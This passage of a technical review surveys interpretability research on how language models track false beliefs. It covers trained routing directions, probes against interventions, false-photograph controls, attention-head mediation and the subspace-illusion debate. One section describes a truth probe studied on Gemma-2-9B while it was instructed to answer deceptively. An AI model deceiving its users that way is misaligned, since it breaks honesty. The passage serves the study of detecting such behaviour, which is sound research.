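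They also trained a linear probe on the colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict whether each word came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was 1.000 in layers 1 to 28 and near chance with shuffled labels. In the same model, the slot's transfer was 0.92. The probe's perfect score is not very impressive, since a single attention head could produce it by copying something from "believes" to the colour word.

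Swapping the slot's contents changes the colour the model gives in answer to either question, so the slot does not select between belief and reality. Those directions therefore can't be what makes the model answer "blue" about Anna and "red" about the cup.

The model may still use the decodable label. The training rewarded directions that carry the donor's colour and gave no reward for including the label. When the question is about Anna, later layers have to find the colour in the sentence about her belief, and they could use a label on each colour word as the address in a lookback. Swapping the slot would leave that address in place.

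A direct test, which Steele and colleagues did not run, would swap only the label's directions between "blue" and "red". If later layers use the label as an address, the model should then answer "red" about Anna and "blue" about reality.

It is also somewhat unclear where they made the swap. In their results, they place the slot at the colour word, but in their methods section they describe an exchange "at the answer token". If they made the swap at the end of the prompt, the slot and the probe belong to different words, so the contrast between them is less direct.

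### A switch at the question

If the slot doesn't select between belief and reality, something else must. Steele and colleagues looked for it at the last token of the question. Suppose the recipient is the story about Anna's cup, followed by "The cup is", which the model would complete with "red". The donor is an unrelated text about another object, such as "Ben believes the hat is green". The researchers copy a few trained directions from the donor into the recipient.

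If these directions carried the donor's colour, the model would answer "green". If they carried an instruction to answer from the belief, it would answer "blue", a colour that the donor doesn't mention. The model answered with the recipient's own believed colour in 100% of cases. The reverse swap, from a text about reality into a question about belief, changed "blue" to "red" just as reliably. Both results held in every model they tested. They call the directions a router because the directions determine which stored colour reaches the answer.

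As with the two drinks in the restaurant stories, a swap that only made the model abandon "red" could also lead to "blue". The controls make this unlikely. The belief router, applied to the opposite switch, had at most 0.16 of the proper router's effect in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.00 in Mistral-7B and at most 0.01 in OLMo-2-7B. The highest figure for any model was 0.28, below the limit of 0.30 that the researchers had set for calling the two routers separate. They set that limit after testing Qwen but before testing Mistral and OLMo, so it is an advance prediction only for those two.

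They conclude that belief and reality have separate routers, rather than a single router that handles both. This is less certain than the routing itself, because the two tests start from different questions. The model answers one from reality and the other from the belief, so the directions may differ partly because the questions do.

A trained direction can control a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce it. To check for this, Steele and colleagues removed the router from ordinary runs without using a donor.

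| Model | Correct on belief | Correct on reality |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.956 → 0.000 | 1.000 → 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 → 0.00 | 0.77 → 0.02 |

In OLMo-2-7B, removing the other router or eight random directions changed accuracy by less than 0.01. The paper describes the control effects in Qwen2.5-7B only as small. This is strong evidence that the models use the router's directions when they answer normally.

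The answers moved to the competing colour, so the model answered "red" about Anna's belief. If they had become random, some would still have been correct. Setting these directions to zero is therefore probably not neutral, and may act like the setting for the opposite question. The ablation also doesn't replace the missing erasure experiment on Noor, because it removes the choice between belief and reality but leaves the information about what the character believes.

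### Failed checks and simple stories

One of the researchers' checks failed. Copying the belief setting into a question already about belief should change nothing, but in the Qwen models it disrupted some answers. The researchers attribute this to donor texts that put the activation slightly outside its normal range. In Mistral the check was uninformative, because the answer stayed the same in 66.7% of cases after the swap and in 63.3% after a random swap. Qwen2.5-7B met the researchers' strictest standard, which includes this check, in three of five training runs.

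The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models were also unreliable on the task itself, answering both kinds of question accurately enough to qualify in only one of five samples of stories. Their transfer still stayed between 0.81 and 0.92 in all five. Qwen2.5-14B qualified in every sample. The 7B models' unreliability matters for the contrast with the probe because the researchers trained a probe only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

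All the experiments used three story templates with a few colours, objects and names. The tests used new combinations of these, 90 for the router and 96 for the slot, but not new kinds of story. In one further check, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

The stories about Anna's cup state her belief, whereas a model has to infer Noor's from what she saw. Steele and colleagues studied inferred beliefs using stories in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna painting. Changing which painter Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer about her belief in 99% of cases. Directions trained on stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones. In Qwen2.5-14B, transfer was 0.74 from stated to inferred beliefs and 0.79 from inferred to stated. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 0.47 and 0.89, so the overlap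 is only partial there.

Inferred and stated beliefs therefore seem to end up in much the same slot. But the router experiments used only stated beliefs, so they don't show how a model separates Noor's belief from what is actually in the pitcher.

Even information that drives one answer may not drive another. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Directions trained to change the colour the model reported did so in every case, but never changed the person it chose. Directions trained to change the person did so in every case, and also changed the reported colour in 32%. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where the colour directions also changed the person in 49% of cases. Each figure comes from a single training run. In Noor's case, directions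 that control the answer to "What does she believe?" could likewise leave the answer to "What will she do?" unchanged.

### Counting shapes in a picture

Steele and colleagues decoded the label but intervened on the colour. Outside theory of mind, Huang and Chang (2025) compared decoding and intervention on the same information in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They studied a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the model computes its answer from that token.

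Researchers trained a 12-layer model to count the black shapes on a grid, which held between one and ten, and it reached 100% accuracy. They then copied activations between paired pictures, such as a picture with two shapes and the same picture with one shape removed. They also used linear probes to test whether the total count could be read from single tokens.

| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does copying change the answer? |
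|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with a shape | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Patch with a shape | Final | Yes, over 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, about 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

The first row shows that information can affect the answer even when a probe reads it poorly. The first shape is in the same place in both pictures, but copying its middle-layer activation from the two-shape picture into the one-shape picture changed the answer from 1 to 2. This may be partly because the probe has a harder task. A patch that only roughly encodes "more than one" could change the answer from 1 to 2, but a probe reading that patch would do badly at choosing among ten counts. Consistent with this, copying one patch in larger pictures often moved the answer towards the donor's count without reaching it. Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs in total, all in one model.

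The second row is the clearest case of decodable information that has no effect, but this is partly due to the model's design, since nothing in the patches can reach the CLS token after the last attention step. Similarly, in a language model, information that a probe decodes from the last layer's output at the word "pitcher" can't influence the answer at the end of the prompt, however accurate the probe is. But the design doesn't fully explain the result, because in one example the effect of copying a patch had disappeared by the tenth layer, with two layers left.

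The third row is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the count. The CLS token keeps collecting information from the patches after the middle layers, so the recipient's own patches can overwrite a copied count. The model might still have used the count that was already there.

Language models can also answer wrongly when the correct answer is decodable at the point where they respond. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assign a different word to each of two keys, with filler text after each assignment. When asked for the first key's word, the model often chose a wrong one. On those errors, a linear probe on the final layer found the correct word 74% of the time when each stretch of filler was 256 tokens long, compared with about 2% by chance. When the filler was twice as long, the model got every question wrong,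 but the probe still found the correct word 39% of the time. These errors resemble Mistral's wrong answers to false-belief questions for which a probe could decode the protagonist's belief.

### Inside a truth probe

A probe's direction can affect a model's behavior even if much of the information the probe decodes does not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a direction that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random true statement above a random false one, is 0.98. The model was told to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False" to each statement.

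They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each lines up with the probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in it affects the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings.

Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output far more than removing the shared ones did, so the probe depended on them but the model mostly didn't. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller on statements not used in the ranking, where removing them flipped 12.2% and 8.5% of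 answers, respectively.

The next table compares sets of 16 features with the whole probe direction, averaged over five runs.

| Removed from the activation | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's reading | 17.6% |
| Features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features with the largest effect on the preference | 5.4% |
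| Random features | 0.8% |

The first row qualifies the paper's title, because the model uses something along the decodable direction. The second row narrows the claim further, because features chosen for both their activity and their alignment with the probe account for nearly as much of the effect as removing the whole direction. A feature contributes to the probe's reading only if it is both active and aligned, so the features most closely aligned with a probe are not necessarily the ones the model uses.

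It is also unclear whether these features represent truth. In one test of 800 statements, 90 answers flipped, 86 from "True" to "False" and four the other way. Features that merely favour the word "True" would produce the same pattern, much as pushing a model towards the word "oat" can look like better belief tracking. All of this evidence comes from one layer of one model.

### Readable before causal?

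*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) makes the broadest claim, that representations become readable during training before they become causal. The study used Pythia models of six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each saved at eight points in training, the earliest at step 1,000 of 143,000. Probes for the correct answers on four simple tasks reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every size and every point.

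Xun then added each probe's direction to the activation and compared the change in the answer score with the change produced by random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training point, the difference was within two standard deviations. The difference was negative in four of the others, meaning that steering towards the answer made it less likely, and positive in one.

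These results show that an accurate probe may give a useless steering direction. They barely support the word "before", because Xun almost never observed the models reaching the causal stage. The one positive effect, in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, was gone by step 16,000. With 48 comparisons and this threshold, chance alone would produce about one positive result. A replication on two OLMo-2 models found the same pattern with smaller effects, and the rules Xun had set in advance limited its verdict to "weak".

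The early probe results are also hard to interpret. At step 1,000, the 12-billion-parameter model's own answers were almost at chance, with an AUROC of 0.524. A probe could still read the label nearly perfectly, perhaps because the label can be inferred from surface features of the prompt. Probing the same models before any training would have tested this. By the end of training, the model's own AUROC was 0.909, but steering still had no reliable effect. These later null results are more informative than the early ones because the model could by then do the task.

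Xun also proposes a mechanism. In the largest model, activations along the probe's direction grew 57-fold during training, while the effect of steering at the end was about 0.1% of their size. But this percentage divides a change in answer score by the size of an activation, which has different units. It would shrink as activations grew even if the effect of steering stayed the same. The measurements are also coarse. The largest effect at the standard strength was 0.016, below the typical random effect in the two largest models (0.029 and 0.033).

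Xun argues that the strength of the edits doesn't explain the null results, because stronger edits had no more effect. The choice of direction could explain them, since a direction that decodes a concept well is often poor at changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested directions ranging from a probe's weights to the difference between class averages, and found that the best direction for steering was closer to that difference than the best one for probing was. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later layers made them much better for steering, while their median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

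Even steering along the difference between averages can fail where swapping trained directions succeeds. In their companion paper, Steele and colleagues tried to make Qwen2.5-3B switch from a cup's real colour to its colour in a painting. Steering along the difference between averages worked in 48% of cases, within the range of 16% to 58% for twenty random directions. Swapping two trained directions worked in 97% of cases and swapping four in 100%, compared with 58% for a random direction. If they had tried only the difference between averages, they would have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the distinction.

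## Is the mechanism that drives the answers specific to minds?

In the experiments that have tested this, the mechanism is mostly not specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues found that attention heads which help Qwen2.5-14B answer questions about outdated beliefs do much the same for questions about outdated photographs and copied lists in computer code. An intervention can show that an internal state drives a model's answers about beliefs without showing that the state represents anything about a mind.

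Suppose that changing one of a model's internal states changes its answer from "oat" to "almond" in the story where Noor misses the swap. The state could represent Noor's belief that the pitcher holds oat milk, or it could represent that the question is about a record made before the last change. If the pitcher had been labeled "oat" before the swap, a state of the second kind would also help the model answer what is written on the label, even though a label has no beliefs.

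### The false-photograph control

Psychologists faced this problem with children, and one test they use is the false-photograph task, which Zaitchik introduced in 1990. A child watches someone photograph an object, the object moves, and the child says where it is in the photograph. As in the false-belief task, the child has to keep an outdated record separate from the present situation, but the record is not in anyone's mind. Autistic children, who often fail the false-belief task, did very well on the photograph task, according to a review by Leekam (2016), *Social cognitive impairment and autism*. Brain-imaging studies use the same contrast. *Taking common ground into account* reports more activity for false beliefs than for false photographs in several regions, including the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain. Researchers usually interpret these results to mean that people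 have mechanisms dedicated to thinking about minds.

### Trucks, photographs and copied lists

Sahin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct matched prompts about beliefs, photographs and Python code. The stories came from three templates, about a food truck, a friend's hair colour and a library book.

| | Record keeps the old value | Record has the new value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, then Bob moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice watches Bob move the truck, then drives off | Where would Alice go to find the truck? |
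| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture, then Bob moves the truck | Bob moves the truck, then a photographer takes a picture | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
| Code | `b = a.copy()`, then `a[1] = 'S'` | `b = a`, then `a[1] = 'S'` | What is `b[1]`? |

In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list, so a later change to `a` doesn't affect `b`. The line `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, an alias, so `b` changes too. Sahin and colleagues say a record has diverged when it keeps its old value after the world changes.

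They ran the model on pairs of prompts that differed in whether the record had diverged, in the correct answer, or in both. For each pair, they copied the last-token output of one attention head at a time from the donor prompt to the recipient.

| What differs | Donor | Recipient | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Elm to Juniper, unseen: "Elm" | Juniper to Elm, seen: "Elm" | Juniper |
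| Answer | Elm to Juniper, unseen: "Elm" | Juniper to Elm, unseen: "Juniper" | Elm |
| Both | Elm to Juniper, unseen: "Elm" | Elm to Juniper, seen: "Juniper" | Elm |

When the two prompts differ only in divergence, they have the same correct answer, so a head that carries only the answer would not change the model's output. A head that carries the information that the record is out of date should make the model answer Juniper Lane, the truck's old location in the recipient story, which is wrong for both prompts.

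The mediation score for a head is the change in the logit difference between the predicted answer and the recipient's correct answer:

*s* = [*f*\*(predicted) − *f*\*(correct)] − [*f*(predicted) − *f*(correct)]

Here *f* is the logit of an answer in the ordinary run, and *f*\* is its logit after the swap.

### Two groups of heads

Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers with 40 attention heads each. The heads that mattered most when only divergence changed were in layers 29 to 35, and those that mattered most when only the answer changed were in layers 36 to 46. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.21 across all 1,920 heads. The model therefore seems to compute whether the record is outdated before it retrieves the answer, and to use mostly different heads for each step.

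If each head does only one of these jobs, its score when both things change should be close to the sum of its scores when each changes alone. The correlation between the sums and the actual scores was 0.98, compared with 0.81 for divergence scores alone and 0.72 for answer scores alone. Shuffling the heads within each layer lowered the correlation to at most 0.45 in a version of the analysis that ignores negative scores, so the fit doesn't come merely from both sets of heads being in the right layers. In Gemma-2-27B, the correlation between the sums and the actual scores was 0.99.

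Sahin and colleagues compared the divergence scores between domains to test whether the mechanism is specific to minds, which the additive fit alone cannot show. The belief scores correlated at 0.76 with the photograph scores and at 0.87 with the code scores. The higher correlation with code is surprising, since the photograph prompts use nearly the same stories as the belief prompts.

A correlation of 0.76 means the photograph scores account for about 58% of the variation in the belief scores. Some of the rest is probably noise, but some could come from belief-specific heads. In Qwen, 49 heads passed the test for a reliable effect on beliefs and 19 passed it for photographs. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because the threshold was stricter for photographs and because in Gemma more heads passed for photographs (47) than for beliefs (38).

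### Steering with photographs and code

Two tasks could use the same heads for different purposes. Sahin and colleagues therefore tested whether a signal from one domain works in another. They chose 22 heads that mattered for divergence in belief stories, and computed each head's average difference in output between prompts with up-to-date and outdated records. They did this separately for beliefs, photographs and code. They then steered all 22 heads at once:

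new head output = old head output ± (length of the difference in the steered domain) × (direction of the difference in the source domain)

The sign of the edit depends on whether the record in the prompt is outdated, so the edit always pushes towards the opposite status. The effect is the shift towards the other answer, minus the shift caused by random directions of equal length.

| Prompts | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
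|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 20.9 logits | 23.2 logits (111%) | 15.6 logits (75%) |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The percentages compare each effect with that of the prompts' own direction. On belief prompts, directions from photographs worked slightly better than directions from beliefs, even though the belief directions had the advantage of being tested on the prompts that produced them. When the researchers assigned the directions to the wrong heads, the effect stayed within one logit of zero. Reversing the directions' sign strengthened the original answer, which merely damaging the heads would not do.

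Transfer to the other domains was weaker. On photographs, a code direction had less than a quarter of the effect of the photograph direction, and on code, neither kind of story direction reached 40% of the effect of the code direction. The directions therefore overlap but are not the same. The model's answers to belief prompts may also be easy to shift, so that any roughly aligned direction produces nearly the largest shift possible. The directions would then look more alike on belief prompts than they are.

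A shift of 20.9 logits multiplies the odds of the other answer by about a billion, but Sahin and colleagues don't report how many answers flipped in this experiment. In their separate residual-stream experiment, an average shift of 13.5 logits flipped only 5.3% of the answers to false-belief questions, because the model was so confident in its original answers.

### Out of date, or just mentioned first?

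In all the stories about outdated records, the correct answer is the first place, colour or library section mentioned. When the record is up to date, the correct answer is the second one mentioned. The heads could therefore be signalling that the answer is the first value in the text. Noor's story had the same ambiguity in the experiments on copied belief states.

In code, position could be varied separately. Sahin and colleagues put lists of irrelevant items before and after the relevant lines, and varied which element of the list the question was about. They then compared the outputs of the belief-selected heads across 144 programs. Similarity between outputs closely followed the distinction between copy and alias, with a rank correlation of 0.78, and followed position much less, with a correlation of at most 0.30. They also swapped head outputs between programs whose answers were at exactly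 the same position, and the effects were about as large as without this matching.

Even after the matching, a copy's answer came from the original list and an alias's answer from the later change, so the heads' output could still have meant "the earlier value". Another set of programs included questions about unchanged elements, for which copy and alias give the same answer from the same line. The heads' outputs still differed between copies and aliases after the researchers accounted for whether the value was outdated. This suggests that the heads mark a copy as a separate record rather than select the earlier value. But in these programs the outputs followed the element's position more closely (0.50) than the difference between copy and alias (0.23), and the researchers didn't test whether the signal for unchanged elements affects any answer.

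### Where the later heads look

If the signal controls which value later heads retrieve, changing it should change where they attend. Sahin and colleagues computed the average difference in the residual stream after layer 41 between false-belief and true-belief prompts. They added or subtracted four times this difference at the last token and measured the attention of 26 retrieval heads in layers 42 to 46.

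Before the edit, these heads gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the current one in false-belief stories. In true-belief stories, they gave 6.8% to the old location and 12.0% to the current one. In both kinds of story, the edit reversed which location received more attention.

The change in attention explains only part of the change in the answers. With the steering still on, restoring the heads' original queries undid 21% of the shift in false-belief stories and 58% in true-belief ones, compared with 5% and 7% for other heads in the same layers. Inserting the altered queries into an otherwise normal run reproduced about 30% of the shift in each case. Much of the effect must therefore reach the answer in some other way, especially in false-belief stories. In those stories, the heads attended mainly to the current location after the edit, but the model still nearly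 always named the old one.

Adding the false-belief direction also affected stories with no beliefs in them. It lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 0.900 to 0.634 on 225 simple questions about where something is. The edit didn't disrupt the model in general, since the most likely next word stayed the same 98.7% of the time on 225 other prompts about facts, arithmetic, language and code.

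A general signal for "use the old record" would predict this apparent side effect. Adding that signal to a story in which a librarian moves a book should make the model favour the book's old location, whether or not anyone has a belief about where the book is. To check this, the researchers would need to report where the lost probability went. If it went to the old location, the drop supports their account. If it was spread over unrelated words, the edit was too strong.

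### Paintings, hypotheticals and the past

In their companion paper, Steele and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method. In their stories, an object has one colour in reality and another in a belief, a painting, a hypothetical situation or the past. For each kind of context, they trained a few directions at the end of the prompt to switch the model's answer from the real colour to the other one. They then applied those directions, unchanged, to the remaining kinds of context.

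In Qwen2.5-3B, the trained directions switched every answer in the context they were trained on and about 83% in the others. Random directions switched roughly 37%, so transfer, calculated as in the experiments on belief and reality, was 0.73. It was 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. The researchers had decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism. All three averages meet that threshold, though individual runs fell as low as 0.67 in Qwen and 0.66 in Falcon3. Directions trained on the past also worked for the future, which wasn't among the original contexts. Directions trained on paintings transferred least well.

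Belief was not a special kind of context. Transfer between beliefs and hypothetical situations was slightly better than the usual transfer between different kinds of context. If these models had a separate mechanism for beliefs, that transfer should have been worse than usual.

However, each of these stories has only two colours, one real and one not, so a switch that meant "give the colour that isn't the real one" would transfer perfectly between beliefs, paintings and the past. In another experiment in the same paper, a character used to believe one thing about a cup and now believes another. The directions for the past belief had no effect on questions about the present belief, and vice versa. Models can evidently form separate switches when a story requires them, so the shared switch may exist partly because the simpler stories can be answered without separate ones.

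### The case for specialised parts

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found more specialisation. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning (including code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They examined neurons in the feed-forward blocks rather than attention heads. To estimate each neuron's importance, they multiplied the change in its activation between two versions of a problem by how sensitive the answer is to that neuron.

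The most important 0.1% of neurons overlapped by 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% between domains. When the researchers replaced the activations of neurons important for one social task with those from the other version of each problem, accuracy fell by 7.9% on other social tasks and by 2.0% outside the social domain. This is good evidence that some neurons matter more for social questions than for other questions. Vocabulary alone doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-2, an older model that handles the same words but can't do the reasoning tasks, did not show separate groups for social, physical and formal reasoning.

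These neurons may have little to do with false beliefs. Only two of the nine social tasks concern beliefs or goals. The other seven cover emotions (such as how Ali feels after winning a competition), relationships and norms. None of the 46 tasks involves an outdated photograph or sign. The finding is also compatible with Sahin and colleagues' result, because feed-forward neurons could supply knowledge about people while general-purpose attention heads select which record to use.

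In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models. In each, they zeroed the 1% of units that responded most strongly to ten false-belief stories compared with ten false-photograph stories. Accuracy on three theory-of-mind tests fell no more than when they zeroed random units or the least responsive ones. Zeroing units picked by comparing hard sums with easy ones lowered theory-of-mind accuracy more than zeroing the units picked with the stories.

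Twenty stories is a small set, and Tsvilodub and colleagues found a small extra effect with a much larger one. But if models handle outdated beliefs and photographs with the same components, then comparing the two kinds of story excludes the components that matter, and silencing the rest should have little effect. The null result therefore fits a shared mechanism, but it would also occur if the method doesn't work in language models.

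Sahin and colleagues changed activations only at the last token, so their experiments would miss any belief-specific processing at earlier tokens. The model may already have inferred by then that the record is outdated, and that inference differs across the three domains. In the belief story about the truck, it depends on working out from what Alice can see that she doesn't know about the move. In the photograph story it depends only on the order of events, and in the code it depends on what `.copy()` does. Any mechanism that connects seeing with knowing would operate earlier in the prompt, where Prakash and colleagues found visibility information before it moved to the question.

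General machinery can also represent something specific on a given occasion. When a person uses ordinary arithmetic to work out a restaurant bill, the result is still an amount of money. Similarly, even if the signal isn't specific to minds and tracks outdated records in general, it could represent Noor's belief when the model applies it to Noor.

Even if a model has no machinery dedicated to beliefs, it might not differ from people in that respect. Critics of the false-photograph task point out that an old photograph correctly shows how things were, whereas a false belief is wrong about how things are now. Psychologists therefore devised a false-sign task, in which a signpost points to an ice-cream van's old location after the van has moved. According to Leekam, children's performance on this task correlates strongly with their performance on false-belief tasks, even after accounting for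 age and performance on the photograph task. Training on one can improve performance on the other, and autistic children have difficulty with both. People may therefore use general machinery for misrepresentation when they reason about beliefs. The evidence from brain imaging is mixed. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* found that the two tasks in its title share areas of the left temporoparietal junction but none of the right.

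A person's ability to reason about photographs can differ from their ability to reason about beliefs, whereas Qwen appears to use much the same attention heads for both. Sahin and colleagues have not tested signs, which would be a closer match to false beliefs than either photographs or copied lists.

### What would show a belief-specific component?

One test would need only the directions that Sahin and colleagues already have. For each head, a researcher could remove from the belief direction any component along the photograph or code directions, then steer with the remainder. If the remainder still changed answers about beliefs much more than random directions do, but did not change answers about photographs or code, it would carry something that the other domains lack.

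A stronger test needs stories with more than two possible answers, which Sahin and colleagues also recommend. Suppose the pitcher holds oat milk when Noor last looks. A coworker replaces it with soy milk, someone labels the pitcher "soy", and the coworker then replaces the soy milk with almond milk. Noor believes oat, the label says soy, and the pitcher holds almond. The researcher would copy a candidate signal from a belief question about an unrelated story into the question of what the label says. The answer should change to oat if the signal picks out beliefs, but stay soy if the signal only makes the model answer from a record rather than from what is actually in the pitcher.

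The researcher would also have to vary the order of events, so that "oat" isn't always the first milk in the story. Even then, the answer could change to "oat" because of a general index that distinguishes any two records. To rule this out, the researcher would repeat the test once with two people and once with two labels. A belief-specific signal should change the answer whichever person holds the belief, and have no effect when the only records in the story are labels.

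## When does an intervention give a false result?

An intervention gives a false positive when it changes a model's answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. It gives a false negative when it leaves the answer unchanged even though the model uses the decoded information. False positives are a particular risk when researchers train a direction to change the answer, as in distributed alignment search. False negatives can happen with any method, because an edit can fail for many reasons unrelated to whether the model uses the information.

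### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a false positive that they call an interpretability illusion. Suppose that part of a model's activation is a pair of numbers (*b*, *c*). The first, *b*, is +1 when Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk and −1 when she believes it holds almond milk, but no later layer reads it. The second, *c*, is 0 on every normal input, but later layers would read it with a weight of 3 if it ever changed. The rest of the model contributes −2, so the score for oat minus almond is:

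score = −2 + 3*c*

In a story where Noor believes almond, the activation is (−1, 0), the score is −2 and the model answers almond. The donor is a story where she believes oat, with activation (1, 0). A researcher swaps only the component along the direction (1, 1)/√2. That component is 1/√2 in the donor and −1/√2 in the recipient, so the swap adds √2 times the direction:

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

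The score rises by 3 to +1, and the model answers oat. This looks like a successful swap of Noor's belief, although the model never used *b*. The direction has this effect because it combines a number that differs between the stories with another that can affect the answer.

| What the researcher swaps | New activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Component along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | +1 |
| *b* alone | (1, 0) | −2 |
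| *c* alone | (−1, 0) | −2 |
| The whole pair | (1, 0) | −2 |

The checks in the last two rows expose the problem. One drops the part of the direction that later layers don't read, which leaves only *c*, and the other swaps the whole activation. Some common controls would miss the problem. Checking the activation's length would not reveal it, because the new activation is as long as a normal one. Comparing with random directions would make the false direction look specific, because random directions would have little effect in a large model.

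Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone. The right answer is Mary, because her name has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues had earlier traced this ability to attention heads that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and found no significant contribution from the feed-forward block in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in that block and another in the residual stream just after it, then swapped the activations along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how far the model's preference for the right name fell. A fall of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

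| What they swapped | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole block slightly helps the model. In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects. The false direction still worked on sentences with different names, objects and wording, so testing on new items didn't expose it. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

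They expect the problem to be common in feed-forward blocks. The block in GPT-2 computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the block's output. They recommend training directions in the residual stream instead, because everything an earlier layer computes at a position has to pass through the stream there.

The same mechanism may explain why facts can be edited even in layers where they don't seem to be stored. Hase and colleagues (2023) found this with a method by Meng and colleagues, which changes the output weights of one feed-forward block so that a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, these edits closely resemble a change along one direction of the block's activation. When they removed the unread part of that direction, the edit success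 score fell below 0.001 out of a maximum of 1. Successfully editing Noor's belief in some layer therefore wouldn't show that the model stores it there.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that the check for unread parts can also rule out a faithful direction. Several of them had developed distributed alignment search.

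Their example is a tiny network from the original paper. For an input *x*, its activation is (*x*, 0, *x*) and its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so it outputs *x*. Makelov and colleagues treat the third number as carrying the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't. Swapping an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1 gives an output of 5 along the full direction but only 1.8 along the part that affects the output. The check would therefore count the faithful direction as an illusion.

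This result depends on scaling. The readable part is shorter than the original direction, and Wu and colleagues don't restore it to length 1 before the swap, although Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments. With the length restored, the output is 5 again and the faithful direction passes. But the illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, then passes too, because the output depends on the activations along only one direction and both candidates have a component along it. The check can't distinguish the two in this network, whatever the scaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the feed-forward block outputs 768 numbers rather than one.

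Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 result is too weak to need explaining away. Intervening on the direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. A large relative fall in the logit difference can mean very little. For example, if the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025, the difference has halved but the model behaves as before. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that several components often share a signal, so a component matters if intervening on it consistently halves the model's preference, even if that never changes the answer by itself.

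The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only produce the donor's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

The remaining disagreement is about how to describe the direction. Makelov and colleagues concede that the block could contain two meaningful directions whose effects cancel, but they find it implausible that so many blocks would contain such pairs. In Noor's example, swapping along (1, 1)/√2 adds 3 to the score, and swapping along (1, −1)/√2 subtracts 3. When Noor's belief changes in an ordinary run, these effects cancel exactly, so under either description her belief doesn't affect the answer through this part of the model.

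### When a part has more effect than the whole

The cancellation is an example of a general rule. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that when an activation is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of swapping the parts add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the answer in the opposite direction. Training that rewards a larger effect will tend to find such parts, whether or not they represent the concept more cleanly.

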